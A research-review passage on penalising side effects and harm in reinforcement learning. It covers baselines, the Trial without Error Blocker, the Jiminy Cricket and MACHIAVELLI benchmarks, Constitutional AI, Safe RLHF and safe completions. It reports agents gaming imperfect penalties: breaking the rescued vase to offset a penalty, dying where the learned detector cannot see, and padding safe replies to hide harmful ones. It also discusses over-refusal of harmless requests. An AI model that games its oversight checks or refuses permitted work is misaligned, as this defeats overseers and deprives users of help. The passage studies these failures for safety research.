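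A second baseline avoids the problem by comparing the current world with how it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen.

This baseline fails in another small environment, where a vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break at the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every remaining step. The agent can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Krakovna and colleagues called this offsetting.

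A hypothetical penalty shows why an agent would put the vase back. Suppose that an episode lasts 20 steps, as in the experiment, and that the agent loses one point for each step the vase is off the belt. An agent that removes the vase at step 3 and leaves it off loses 18 points and finishes with 32. If it instead puts the vase back after two steps, it loses only 2 points and finishes with 48. A smaller β narrows the difference but never reverses it, because the agent loses no reward by putting the vase back in this environment.

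The experiment gave the same result. Each agent was scored with a performance function it could not see, an idea from the test suite *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is offsetting, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Two of the measures lowered the score to 0 when they also penalized changes that take time to reverse, even at the best of eight values of β. Because the agent collected its task reward and its deviation fell, the training record would have looked like a success without the hidden performance function, even though the vase broke.

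### The repairs and their gaps

Krakovna and colleagues used a stepwise baseline to remove offsetting. This baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent then receives a penalty for taking the vase off the belt only once, when it earns the reward. On the next step, the baseline already includes the rescued vase, so the agent receives no penalty for leaving it alone.

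They also changed the measure of deviation. Earlier methods asked whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state, which makes every irreversible act equally bad, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead asks how many options the agent has lost:

deviation = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. Suppose ten states are all easily reachable from the baseline. If pushing a box sideways puts one of them out of reach, the deviation is 0.1. If pushing it into a corner puts six out of reach, the deviation is 0.6. The older measure gives 1 for both. In an environment with such a box, agents with the older measure took the short route and pushed it into the corner, while agents with relative reachability took the longer route around it.

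Combined with the stepwise baseline, relative reachability avoided all three bad incentives, as did attainable utility, a related measure of how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. But these tests used tiny grid worlds, and the exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is impractical in much larger environments. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats.

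Delayed harm was harder to handle. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is intact when the agent lets go, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the stepwise baseline. The 2018 method handles this by simulating the future with and without the latest action. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) found a gap in that method in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. In their example, an agent must open a door to go to the store, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage as soon as it opens the door, even if it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

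They recommended returning to a baseline that starts from the beginning of the episode. The vase is intact in that baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door. They combined this baseline with a reward for preserving the ability to complete possible future tasks. In simple environments, the exact version of this method avoided both side effects and interference. Only an approximate version could run on the largest puzzle, where it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

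Returning to the old baseline has a drawback. The formula gives the agent a reason to close the door, but also to put the rescued vase back on the belt, because both undo an effect of its own action. In deterministic environments, the 2020 method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with a do-nothing baseline, so offsetting would probably return in the conveyor belt environment, which the reported results did not include. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, judged the early results promising for some kinds of side effect but found that important challenges remained unsolved.

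### From formulas to learned detectors

These penalties were hand-written and fixed, whereas a judge or cost model generalises from data. In the vase example, the penalty computed the deviation exactly as the designers had defined it, but the definition was wrong. A judge can still fail in the same way if its instructions describe the harm badly, however accurately it follows them.

Offsetting applies only partly to learned harm penalties. It requires a reward that the agent keeps and a penalty that it can later cancel. This is impossible when a judge scores a sales pitch once, after it is finished. An agent that takes many actions might be able to do it, for example if it earns its reward midway and the judge inspects only the final state of the files.

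Interference should be less of a problem for a language model judge, which can usually tell a rescue from a breakage without any baseline. Interference arises because the formula has no information about what people value, so relative reachability gives a state with a broken vase the same weight as any other. As early as 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested learning a general impact penalty from many tasks, and the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues suggested using human feedback to learn which states matter most.

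However, researchers can work out a formula's incentives in advance. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their 2020 method never rewards interference in a deterministic environment. Nobody has a comparable way to derive the mistakes of a large neural network. The 2018 paper predicted that a built-in penalty would be more reliable than one learned from human oversight, because learning depends on how varied the supervised situations are. OpenAI also warned in 2016 that a learned reward might give high scores to behaviour that served no sensible goal.

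Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested a learned detector in *Trial without Error*. A person watched agents play Atari games for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe". The researchers then trained a small neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person. When the Blocker detected a catastrophic action, it substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty.

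In Road Runner, dying on Level 1 counted as the catastrophe. Agents tend to die there deliberately, because a well-timed death lets them repeat part of Level 1, where they score more than on the harder Level 2. The Blocker kept deaths rare at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently missed these deaths because they looked unlike its training examples.

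Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

The learned detector worked perfectly for a simpler harm. In Pong, where the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, the Blocker stopped every attempt, even by an agent that the researchers had previously trained to seek catastrophes. When they kept the penalty but stopped blocking the actions, catastrophes continued at a low rate because the agent forgot how bad they were as it kept learning, and had to cause more of them to relearn it. A small amount of harm late in training therefore doesn't prove that a policy has found harms the detector misses.

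The Pong experiment also showed that keeping a detector up to date can be hard. The Blocker needed about 120 examples of catastrophes. Early in training, one frame in 166 contained a catastrophe, so a person could collect enough examples in four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one frame in 100,000 contained one, and Saunders and colleagues calculated that collecting the same number would take 110 days. AI labels are much cheaper than human ones, but developers who want to retrain a judge on a policy's recent outputs face the same scarcity, because the better the penalty has worked, the more outputs they must search to find the remaining harm.

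## Text adventures with a learned moral penalty

In a text adventure, researchers can label every harmful act before training starts, because the acts are written into the game. They can then train an agent against a fallible detector and use the labels to measure how much harm the agent does. Jiminy Cricket and MACHIAVELLI are two benchmarks that allow this, and in both, an imprecise penalty reduced labelled harm with little loss of points.

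### Labelling 25 games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 Infocom games from the 1980s, including *Zork* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The player types commands and earns points for solving puzzles. Students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of source code, marking each morally significant event. They gave killing a person a severity of 3, theft 2, and trespassing or lying 1. When two annotators independently labelled the same 42 scenarios, they agreed on the broad category every time and on the severity 95% of the time.

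The games often reward bad behaviour. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were labelled immoral, meaning that they had a bad aspect, even if they were justified overall. A playthrough's immorality score, the measure of true harm, is the summed severity of the harm the agent does to others. The researchers intended the labels for evaluation only.

### A ban and a penalty

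The agent uses the language model GPT-2 to propose commands. A second network estimates each command's Q-value, which is the total future reward expected after choosing it. The agent then picks a command with probability proportional to exp(Q).

To detect harm, Hendrycks and colleagues used a classifier trained on ETHICS, a collection of short moral scenarios that do not come from the games. It receives only the command, in the form "I take the lamp.", and outputs a score for how immoral the action is. If the score is above a threshold, the agent uses

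adjusted value = Q − 10

Subtracting 10 makes a command about 22,000 times less likely relative to the alternatives, which effectively bans it. The researchers also tried an ordinary harm penalty, which subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each flagged action. They also ran both methods with the true labels instead of the classifier.

The classifier was not very good. Given one immoral command and one other command from the games, it scored the immoral one higher 72.5% of the time. The researchers set the threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate on commands generated along the expert walkthroughs. This required the game labels, so the detector was not fully independent of the harm measure, but tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting.

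They started agents at five different points in each game, and measured progress as the share of the remaining points that the agent earned.

| Agent | Immorality | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Trained for points only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Penalty, true labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Ban, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Ban, true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
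| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

With the classifier, the ban reduced immorality by 39% and barely affected progress. (The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its tables.) Just over half of the 39% reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. Across the other 23, immorality fell by about a quarter, though it rose in three of them.

A ban based on the true labels lowered immorality by 3.00, while a ban based on the classifier lowered it by 1.23, so the classifier's errors lost about 60% of the possible improvement. With the penalty, they lost about half of it.

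The classifier's imprecision also limited how much a stronger penalty could help. Replacing the penalty with a ban lowered immorality by 1.13 when the agent had the true labels, but by only 0.25 when it had the classifier. The ban and the penalty differ in more than strength, because the ban acts directly on the choice of command, while the agent has to learn from the penalty. Still, the result fits the sales example, where a larger λ increased the punishment only for lies that the judge caught.

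Precise labels were not enough either. Even with perfect detection, the penalty left an immorality score of 1.26, probably because 0.5 is a small deduction. If two commands are otherwise equally good, lowering the Q-value of one by 0.5 makes it only 1.6 times less likely to be chosen. The agent still benefits from a harmful action if the harm gains it more than half a point.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting ten times the classifier's raw score, without a threshold. Progress fell to 3.08% and immorality was 2.42, worse than the ordinary ban on both measures. They attribute this to noise. Without a threshold, harmless commands also lose value according to their classifier scores, which distorts the agent's choice among them.

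With another classifier, trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is, total immorality was 2.44, higher than with the standard ban, but immorality from the most severe acts fell from 0.054 to 0.040. Which classifier is better therefore depends on how much worse a murder is than a theft, and the standard score counts a murder as only one and a half thefts.

### MACHIAVELLI

Pan and colleagues introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023. It contains 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes in total, and the player picks from a list of actions instead of typing commands. Its labels cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation, such as deception and stealing, as well as power-seeking and harm to other characters' well-being.

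In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran several of the benchmark's agents on ten of its 30 test games. One agent trained only to score points. Another trained with Pan and colleagues' "artificial conscience". This model predicts immorality, harm to well-being and power-seeking for each action, and lowers the Q-value of any action that scores above a threshold. The results below give points as a percentage of those available and harm scores relative to an agent that chooses actions at random.

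| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| LLaMA 2 7B with ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |

The artificial conscience eliminated about 90% of the violations that training for points had added, while lowering the agent's score by only 7%. This is a better result than in Jiminy Cricket, because here training for points had substantially increased harm. Asking LLaMA 2 7B to be "a good and moral person" reduced violations slightly, but this result is less informative because the model is small, dates from 2023, and scored hardly more points than random play.

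Violations varied widely between games. The agent trained only for points had an average killing score of 162, with a standard deviation of 190. Violations are also counted over a whole playthrough, so an agent that plays for longer can commit more of them without choosing worse actions. Mujtaba and colleagues mention that loops between scenes lengthen some playthroughs and affect the points earned. The points-only agent scored at least 30% above random on all fifteen harm and power measures, from spying to accumulating money, as would be expected if it also played for longer. Differences in length of play may therefore explain some of the rise in violations and some of the fall under the artificial conscience.

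These results include no version of the artificial conscience that uses the true labels, but another pair of agents allows a comparison. Mujtaba and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each kind of harm on the benchmark's training games. At full strength, their method ignores points and chooses actions only to avoid one kind of harm, as judged by its classifier. An oracle agent does the same with the true labels. Both earn about as few points as random play.

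| Harm avoided | Score with classifier | Score with true labels | Share of possible reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 50 | 30 | 71% |
| Deception | 65 | 34 | 54% |
| Non-physical harm | 59 | 16 | 49% |
| Unfairness | 90 | 23 | 13% |

The unfairness classifier was by far the weakest, detecting 67% of unfair actions, while the killing classifier detected 94% of killings. The researchers attribute its weakness to the small number of training examples. Unfairness may also be harder to recognise from one scene because it often depends on how a character has treated other people.

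Precision, the share of a classifier's flags that are correct, can make a useful detector look very poor. The stealing classifier caught 98% of thefts, but its published scores imply that only about 6% of its flags were correct. Thefts are so rare that a false-alarm rate of about 8% produces far more false flags than true ones. The break-even condition, however, depends on the detection and false-alarm rates, not on precision. A ratio of 98 to 8 is good by that standard, so developers shouldn't reject a harm penalty merely because most of its flags are wrong.

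### What the penalties missed

The Jiminy Cricket classifier was not given the scene, so it scores "I take the coat." the same whether the coat belongs to the player, which makes it ordinary play, or to someone else, which makes it theft. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a reward penalty has an advantage over a ban here because it can depend on what happened after the action, though only the game's labels used that information and their classifier did not.

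Delayed harm is a problem even with perfect labels. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that MACHIAVELLI gives each action the labels of the scene that immediately follows, so a choice that leads to a killing ten scenes later may not be labeled harmful. By the time the killing is an available action, every alternative may be harmful too. Mujtaba and colleagues found scenes where every option involved a violation. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.13 of immorality under the true-label ban to situations that the agent could not avoid. A ban applied to one action at a time cannot keep the agent out of such situations.

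Small harms can also add up, because an action just below the threshold is not penalized, however often the agent repeats it. In Jiminy Cricket, agents earned most of their points early in an episode but continued to do harm at a nearly constant rate, so they did more harm for each of the last few points. The classifier's ban lowered that rate, but harm still accumulated.

Agents can also swap one harm for another. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents away from particular harms, deception and spying tended to rise as killing and physical harm fell, and vice versa. They think this is because the alternative to a violation in these games is often a milder one, such as lying to a guard instead of killing him. Replacing killing with lying may be an improvement, but a developer who tracked only killings would not notice the extra lies.

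The labels themselves contain errors. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a detector of misaligned behaviour on MACHIAVELLI, attributes the limit on the detector's accuracy partly to the annotations. In one example, the power-seeking label wrongly marks taking an afternoon nap as worse than pretending to be a rich guest. Some of a penalty's apparent imprecision may therefore come from errors in the labels used to measure true harm.

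### Why harm fell anyway

In Jiminy Cricket, harm seldom helped the agent much, and often didn't help at all. Training for points raised the immorality score only from 2.75 to 3.13, and banning nearly all immoral actions reduced progress by 0.16 percentage points. In *Starcross*, for example, the agent trained for points had an immorality score of 10.76 and made no progress. Even a mediocre detector can work against harm that brings no extra reward, as in the worked model.

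This may not hold for agents that get further into the games, since the human experts did a good deal of harm on the way to a full score. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, tested language models on the same 25 games without training them on a harm penalty. GPT-5 reached 38% progress with a harm score of 17.2. With the games' official hint booklets, it reached 70% and its harm score rose to 21.8. The hints increased harm for nine of the twelve models in the main results. (These figures are not comparable with those from 2021, because Phan and colleagues allowed 500 steps instead of 100 and measured progress by story milestones instead of points.)

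Even so, much of the harm looks avoidable. Without hints, Grok 4 and o3 both made about 31% progress, but Grok 4's harm score was 30.4 and o3's was 18.7. A penalty might therefore reduce harm in stronger agents without much loss of progress. Researchers now also use both benchmarks to compare finished models, which is different from training a policy against a learned penalty. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists MACHIAVELLI and the TextQuests harm score among the six tests in its Risk Index.

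The games also leave little room for rewording. A MACHIAVELLI agent can choose a different action from the list but cannot describe the same action in more innocent terms. Jiminy Cricket allows free text, but only commands the game's parser accepts change anything, as *Persona Dynamics* (2025) notes. The sales agent could switch to wording the judge missed, whereas a player who wants to kill a character has only a few verbs that work. The classifier might still have missed some synonyms. The published results do not compare its flags with the labels during training, so they cannot show whether the remaining harm shifted towards commands it missed.

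The detector reduced harm in most of the games without training data from them. It was trained on ETHICS, which contains no Infocom commands. Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers had an easier task because they were trained on other games with the same kinds of labels.

It is less clear how much the short training runs helped. The Jiminy Cricket agents trained for 15,000 steps and the MACHIAVELLI agents for 50,000, with a separate agent for each game. The agent with the classifier's ban behaved better than the unrestricted one throughout its training and showed no sign of the late rebound in the worked example. But an agent that completes less than 4% of a game has had little chance to discover which undetected harms increase its reward.

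## Harmlessness training for chat assistants

A chat assistant can word the same content in far more ways than a player typing commands in a text adventure can. Training against an imprecise measure of harm still made early assistants much less harmful, but it also taught them unwanted habits, such as giving stock reassurances and refusing to answer harmless questions.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to make an assistant less evasive. Anthropic had trained the assistant with human feedback, and it often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies for being harmless. The new method replaced their harm labels with AI feedback based on a short list of written principles, the "constitution".

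The first stage produced better replies for a model to imitate. It started with a model trained only to be helpful, which recommended an app when a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers had this model criticise its reply and then rewrite it without the harmful content. The rewritten reply called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers did this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, choosing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful replies. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm.

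In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to a harmful prompt, and another language model chooses between them according to a principle. One principle favours the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers mixed these AI labels with human comparisons of helpfulness, trained one preference model on both, and used its score as the reward for reinforcement learning. This score measures both helpfulness and harmlessness, so harm lowers it without a separate penalty.

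To test the result, crowdworkers chatted with pairs of models and picked the better reply at each turn, making about 8,100 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,300 for helpfulness. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the models trained with AI feedback less harmful than those trained with human feedback. The researchers had told these workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The workers who produced the older labels had no such instruction, so part of the improvement reflects the change in instructions.

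Bai and colleagues also used a second measure of harm, which did not depend on comparing models. They trained a language model to predict how harmful people would rate a conversation, from 0 to 4, and applied it to 64 prompts held out of training. Predicted harm fell steadily during training with AI feedback and rose in a model trained only for helpfulness. They caution that these scores may be poorly calibrated, but the two measures together are good evidence that harm fell.

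Too much training made the replies worse. Over-trained models reacted too harshly to harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model explained why they are not, then added "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting. Reassurance probably won many of the AI comparisons because it sounds kind, so training spread it to replies where it didn't belong. Developers can catch this during training by checking how often phrases recur. This behavior differs from reward hacking of a harm penalty because there is no evidence that the over-trained models did more harm.

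Bai and colleagues tried several fixes and judged them by reading replies. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, and they used 16 principles instead of one to make the labels more robust. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave its choice a probability near 100%, and the assistant trained on those labels gave more extreme replies. They therefore capped the probabilities at both ends, and a range of 40% to 60% worked best.

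In Constitutional AI (2022), the principles guided the critiques and the labels, but the finished assistant did not consult them. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI later trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 to reason about a written safety policy before answering. For GPT-5, OpenAI also stopped rewarding the model for refusing correctly and began scoring the content of its replies.

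### Safe RLHF

Training a single preference model requires trading helpfulness off against harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless, so a rater who can give only one verdict must weigh the two. Dai and colleagues avoided this by using separate reward and cost models and asking crowdworkers to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The crowdworkers also labelled each reply safe or unsafe, with safe meaning it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

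Dai and colleagues trained the cost model on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. It scores harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below zero. Ideally, every reply would score below zero, but they considered that too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. They limited the average cost instead, using a weight λ that adapts to that average during training.

Safe RLHF trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. In each round, people labeled new replies, and these labels were used to train new reward and cost models. The second and third rounds also included a search for prompts that still produced harmful replies. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's replies harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's, and rated the final model as more helpful.

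The penalty was imperfect but still produced a large, real reduction. Across the three rounds, the cost models gave between 84.5% and 95.6% of test replies a score with the correct sign. Retraining them on new replies probably helped, because it gave the policy less time to exploit any one model's mistakes.

The adaptive weight seems to have helped too. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The highest and lowest each improved one aim at the expense of the other, and in comparisons judged by GPT-4, even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive one.

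### Safe replies that offset harmful ones

A limit on average cost lets very safe replies to some prompts offset harmful replies to others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, two replies have costs of −10 and 5. Their average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, although the second reply is harmful.

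To see how training might get there, suppose the two replies initially have harm penalties of −2 and 5, so the average is over the limit.

| | First reply | Second reply | Average cost | Average with negative costs set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Harmful reply corrected | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Safe reply made safer | −10 | 5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

Suppose that correcting a detailed harmful answer and adding another warning to a safe reply would both bring the average harm penalty within the limit, and that adding the warning would lower it more, even though the harmful answer stays unchanged. Training favours whichever change loses less helpfulness reward. Correcting the harmful answer may lose a lot, while adding the warning may lose very little.

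The last column shows the fix from Peng and colleagues, called rectified policy optimisation. It sets negative costs to zero before averaging, so safe replies cannot offset harmful ones. Safe replies train the policy only on helpfulness, and the penalty applies only to harmful replies. The penalty weight rises, up to a cap, as long as any harmful replies remain, and it never falls.

To test this, they took a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its replies were harmful according to the cost model. Training with a limit on average cost did not make it any safer. Training with the rectified penalty reduced the number of harmful replies. They then compared complete training runs on two small models:

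| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe replies, by cost model | Safe replies, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Rectified | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

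The Llama rows are the fairer comparison because Peng and colleagues trained those versions themselves, whereas they used the released Safe RLHF model for Alpaca. After Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was almost 7 points below zero, but its own cost model still scored 23% of the replies as harmful. The rectified penalty cut that share to under 9%. Helpfulness, as scored by the reward model, rose slightly with the rectified penalty and fell with Safe RLHF.

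GPT-4 and the cost model graded mostly different prompts, and there was already a gap of about 20 points before training, so the gap between the last two columns is not a reliable measure of the harm that the cost model missed. GPT-4 still rated about three in ten replies unsafe after the repair. Setting negative costs to zero prevents offsetting, but it does not correct the cost model's mistakes.

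Developers can easily detect compensation by counting replies with a cost above zero, because the cost model scores the harmful replies correctly and the averaging hides them. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also proposes a rectified penalty, but applies it to the average cost of a whole batch. Its cost scores run from 0 to 1, which reduces offsetting but does not eliminate it. If the limit were 0.5, replies scored at 0.05 and 0.9 would average 0.475 and incur no penalty.

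### A cost model that reacts to alarming words

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also claims that Dai and colleagues' cost model responds to alarming words instead of harmful content. The paper promotes a rival cost model, so its examples may not be typical. They compare how the two models scored identical replies, with scores above 0.5 counting as unsafe:

| Request | Reply | Safe RLHF cost model | Rival cost model | Human label |
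|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a character in a book could pick a lock | Impossible without a lockpick; call a locksmith | 0.80 | 0.05 | Safe |
| How to get government data by social engineering | Refusal, calling it dangerous and unethical | 0.70 | 0.35 | Safe |
| How to take large groups across borders undetected | A warning that it is illegal, with advice on legal travel | 0.68 | 0.36 | Safe |
| How citizens in a dystopian plot could smuggle information | A list of methods, including codes and encryption | 0.84 | 0.99 | Unsafe |

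In the first three rows, the Safe RLHF cost model penalised harmless replies, one of them a plain refusal. A policy trained on such scores could lower its recorded cost by dropping words like "dangerous" from its refusals, without becoming less harmful. According to the paper, harmful replies can also go undetected if they avoid alarming words. That would allow the same substitution as in the sales example, where hints replaced outright lies. But the only errors in these pairs are false alarms, and both models detected the one harmful reply.

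A larger test, on 1,000 replies from the Safe RLHF test data, also found false alarms instead of missed harm. The older cost model caught all 534 harmful replies but flagged 422 of the 466 harmless ones. Its accuracy was 58%, far below the 84.5% to 95.6% that Dai and colleagues reported. A different version of the model or a different cut-off might explain the gap. A misplaced cut-off need not ruin training, because the policy can still learn from the difference in cost between two flagged replies.

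The rival model seems more lenient. Both models scored 1,000 replies written by the Safe RLHF policy, and human experts checked them. The rival passed 786 replies as safe, of which the experts considered 72 unsafe. The older model passed 94, of which they considered 8 unsafe. In this test, switching to the rival would have greatly reduced false alarms but let more harmful replies through.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* attributes the false alarms to the way the cost model learns from rankings. Training on a ranking of two harmless replies raises the score of the slightly worse one. Five replies give ten rankings but only five labels, and in the paper's toy calculation this pushes a harmless reply just above zero. However, in the formula that Dai and colleagues published, every ranking comes with the labels of both replies. If the toy calculation uses one label per ranking, the harmless reply settles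 at −0.45, so the explanation doesn't seem to fit the cost model that the paper criticises.

The best evidence for the rival cost model comes from policies trained with each combination of old and new components. The researchers tested them on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of requests designed to get past safety training. People judged 57% of replies safe with the original Safe RLHF method, 71% when only the cost model was replaced, and 91.5% when the training objective was also replaced. WildGuard, a safety classifier, gave similar results.

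Better training data may explain some of that gain, because the rival's developers wrote 200 prompts in the style of JailbreakBench when they assembled their data. The Safe RLHF policy's replies also cast some doubt on the keyword explanation. In one, the policy called money laundering "a highly illegal activity" and then described how to do it, which would be unlikely if it had learned to avoid alarming words.

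### Over-refusal

Policies can react to superficial wording too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that models fine-tuned on harmful requests paired with refusals learned to associate refusal with wording in those requests, including harmless wording. For example, if many of the harmful requests asked for "step-by-step instructions", a model might also refuse to give step-by-step instructions for repairing a bicycle.

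Over-refusal, the opposite error to reward hacking of a harm penalty, reduces true harm but also reduces usefulness. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained with correct safety labels can still reject harmless requests, so more accurate labels may not prevent over-refusal.

A developer who measured only harm would mistake over-refusal for success. Researchers therefore also test models on harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest, for example, has 250 of these and 200 harmful requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) argues for measuring over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests together, because stronger safety training can reduce harmful compliance while increasing over-refusal.

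One remedy is to reward the model for answering. *SAVeR²* (2026) adds three rewards on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones: one for recognising in the reasoning that the request is harmless, one for giving an answer consistent with that reasoning, and one for being correct and helpful. Like the penalty for non-pitches in the sales example, these rewards reduce the model's incentive to do nothing.

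### Scoring the reply instead of the refusal

Yuan and colleagues argue that training models to refuse can make them both too willing and too reluctant to answer, because the model learns to judge the request instead of its own answer. They gave o3 two requests for the same details about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

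Under OpenAI's safe-completions approach, the model can answer fully, give general information without operational detail, or decline and suggest something else. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity so that it depends on whether a reply would make harm materially easier, instead of whether the user wanted advice on wrongdoing. The model can therefore give a broad overview when asked how car thieves operate. It should still refuse if a user states a clear intention to cause harm.

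During reinforcement learning, AI graders score each reply from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so it receives no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but receives little reward because it isn't helpful. A refusal that includes an explanation and good alternatives can receive more, since the helpfulness score includes indirect help.

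The sales example shows how multiplying the reward by a safety score differs from subtracting a penalty. Suppose a flag sets the safety score to 0, and lies still sell 90% of the time and honest pitches 50%. With the good judge, a lie earns 0.09 on average and an honest pitch earns 0.475. With the poor judge, a lie earns 0.63 and an honest pitch earns 0.40, so the agent learns to lie. Not pitching always earns 0.

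Multiplying the scores works better than subtracting a penalty when the judge raises false alarms. If a judge flags 90% of lies and 60% of honest pitches, no penalty weight makes honesty the best option, but with multiplication honesty scores 0.20 and lying 0.09. Multiplying works worse when the judge misses harm. If a judge flags 40% of lies and no honest pitches, any penalty weight above 1 makes honesty score higher than lying. With multiplication, a lie scores 0.54 and an honest pitch 0.50, and there is no weight to raise to correct this. Multiplying therefore suits developers whose main problem is over-refusal and whose safety grader rarely misses harm.

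Yuan and colleagues compared safe completions with refusal training in two pairs of models: a controlled pair that differed only in safety training, and o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and sampled four replies to each. In the controlled pair, safe completions made replies safer on dual-use prompts, which seem legitimate but could lead to harm if answered in detail. Safety was about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. In both pairs, the model trained with safe completions had less severe violations and gave substantially more helpful replies.

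The controlled pair is good evidence that the change in training caused the improvement, but weaker evidence of how much true harm fell. The main grader was a reasoning model that applied OpenAI's content policies, and the training reward had also measured compliance with those policies, so both could miss the same harms. Human reviewers reached similar conclusions, which partly answers this concern. The evaluation also covered only chat replies, and chat training can leave a model's behaviour as an agent unchanged.

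Yuan and colleagues averaged helpfulness only over safe replies, which further complicates the helpfulness results. Their average omits the detailed but unsafe answers that refusal-trained models sometimes give, which users may have found very helpful. GPT-5 declined to give any figures for the pyrotechnics question that o3 answered in full, but it suggested safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. That is more useful than a bare refusal, but a licensed technician with an innocent reason for asking would have received less help than from o3.

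## Training on user approval with an AI veto

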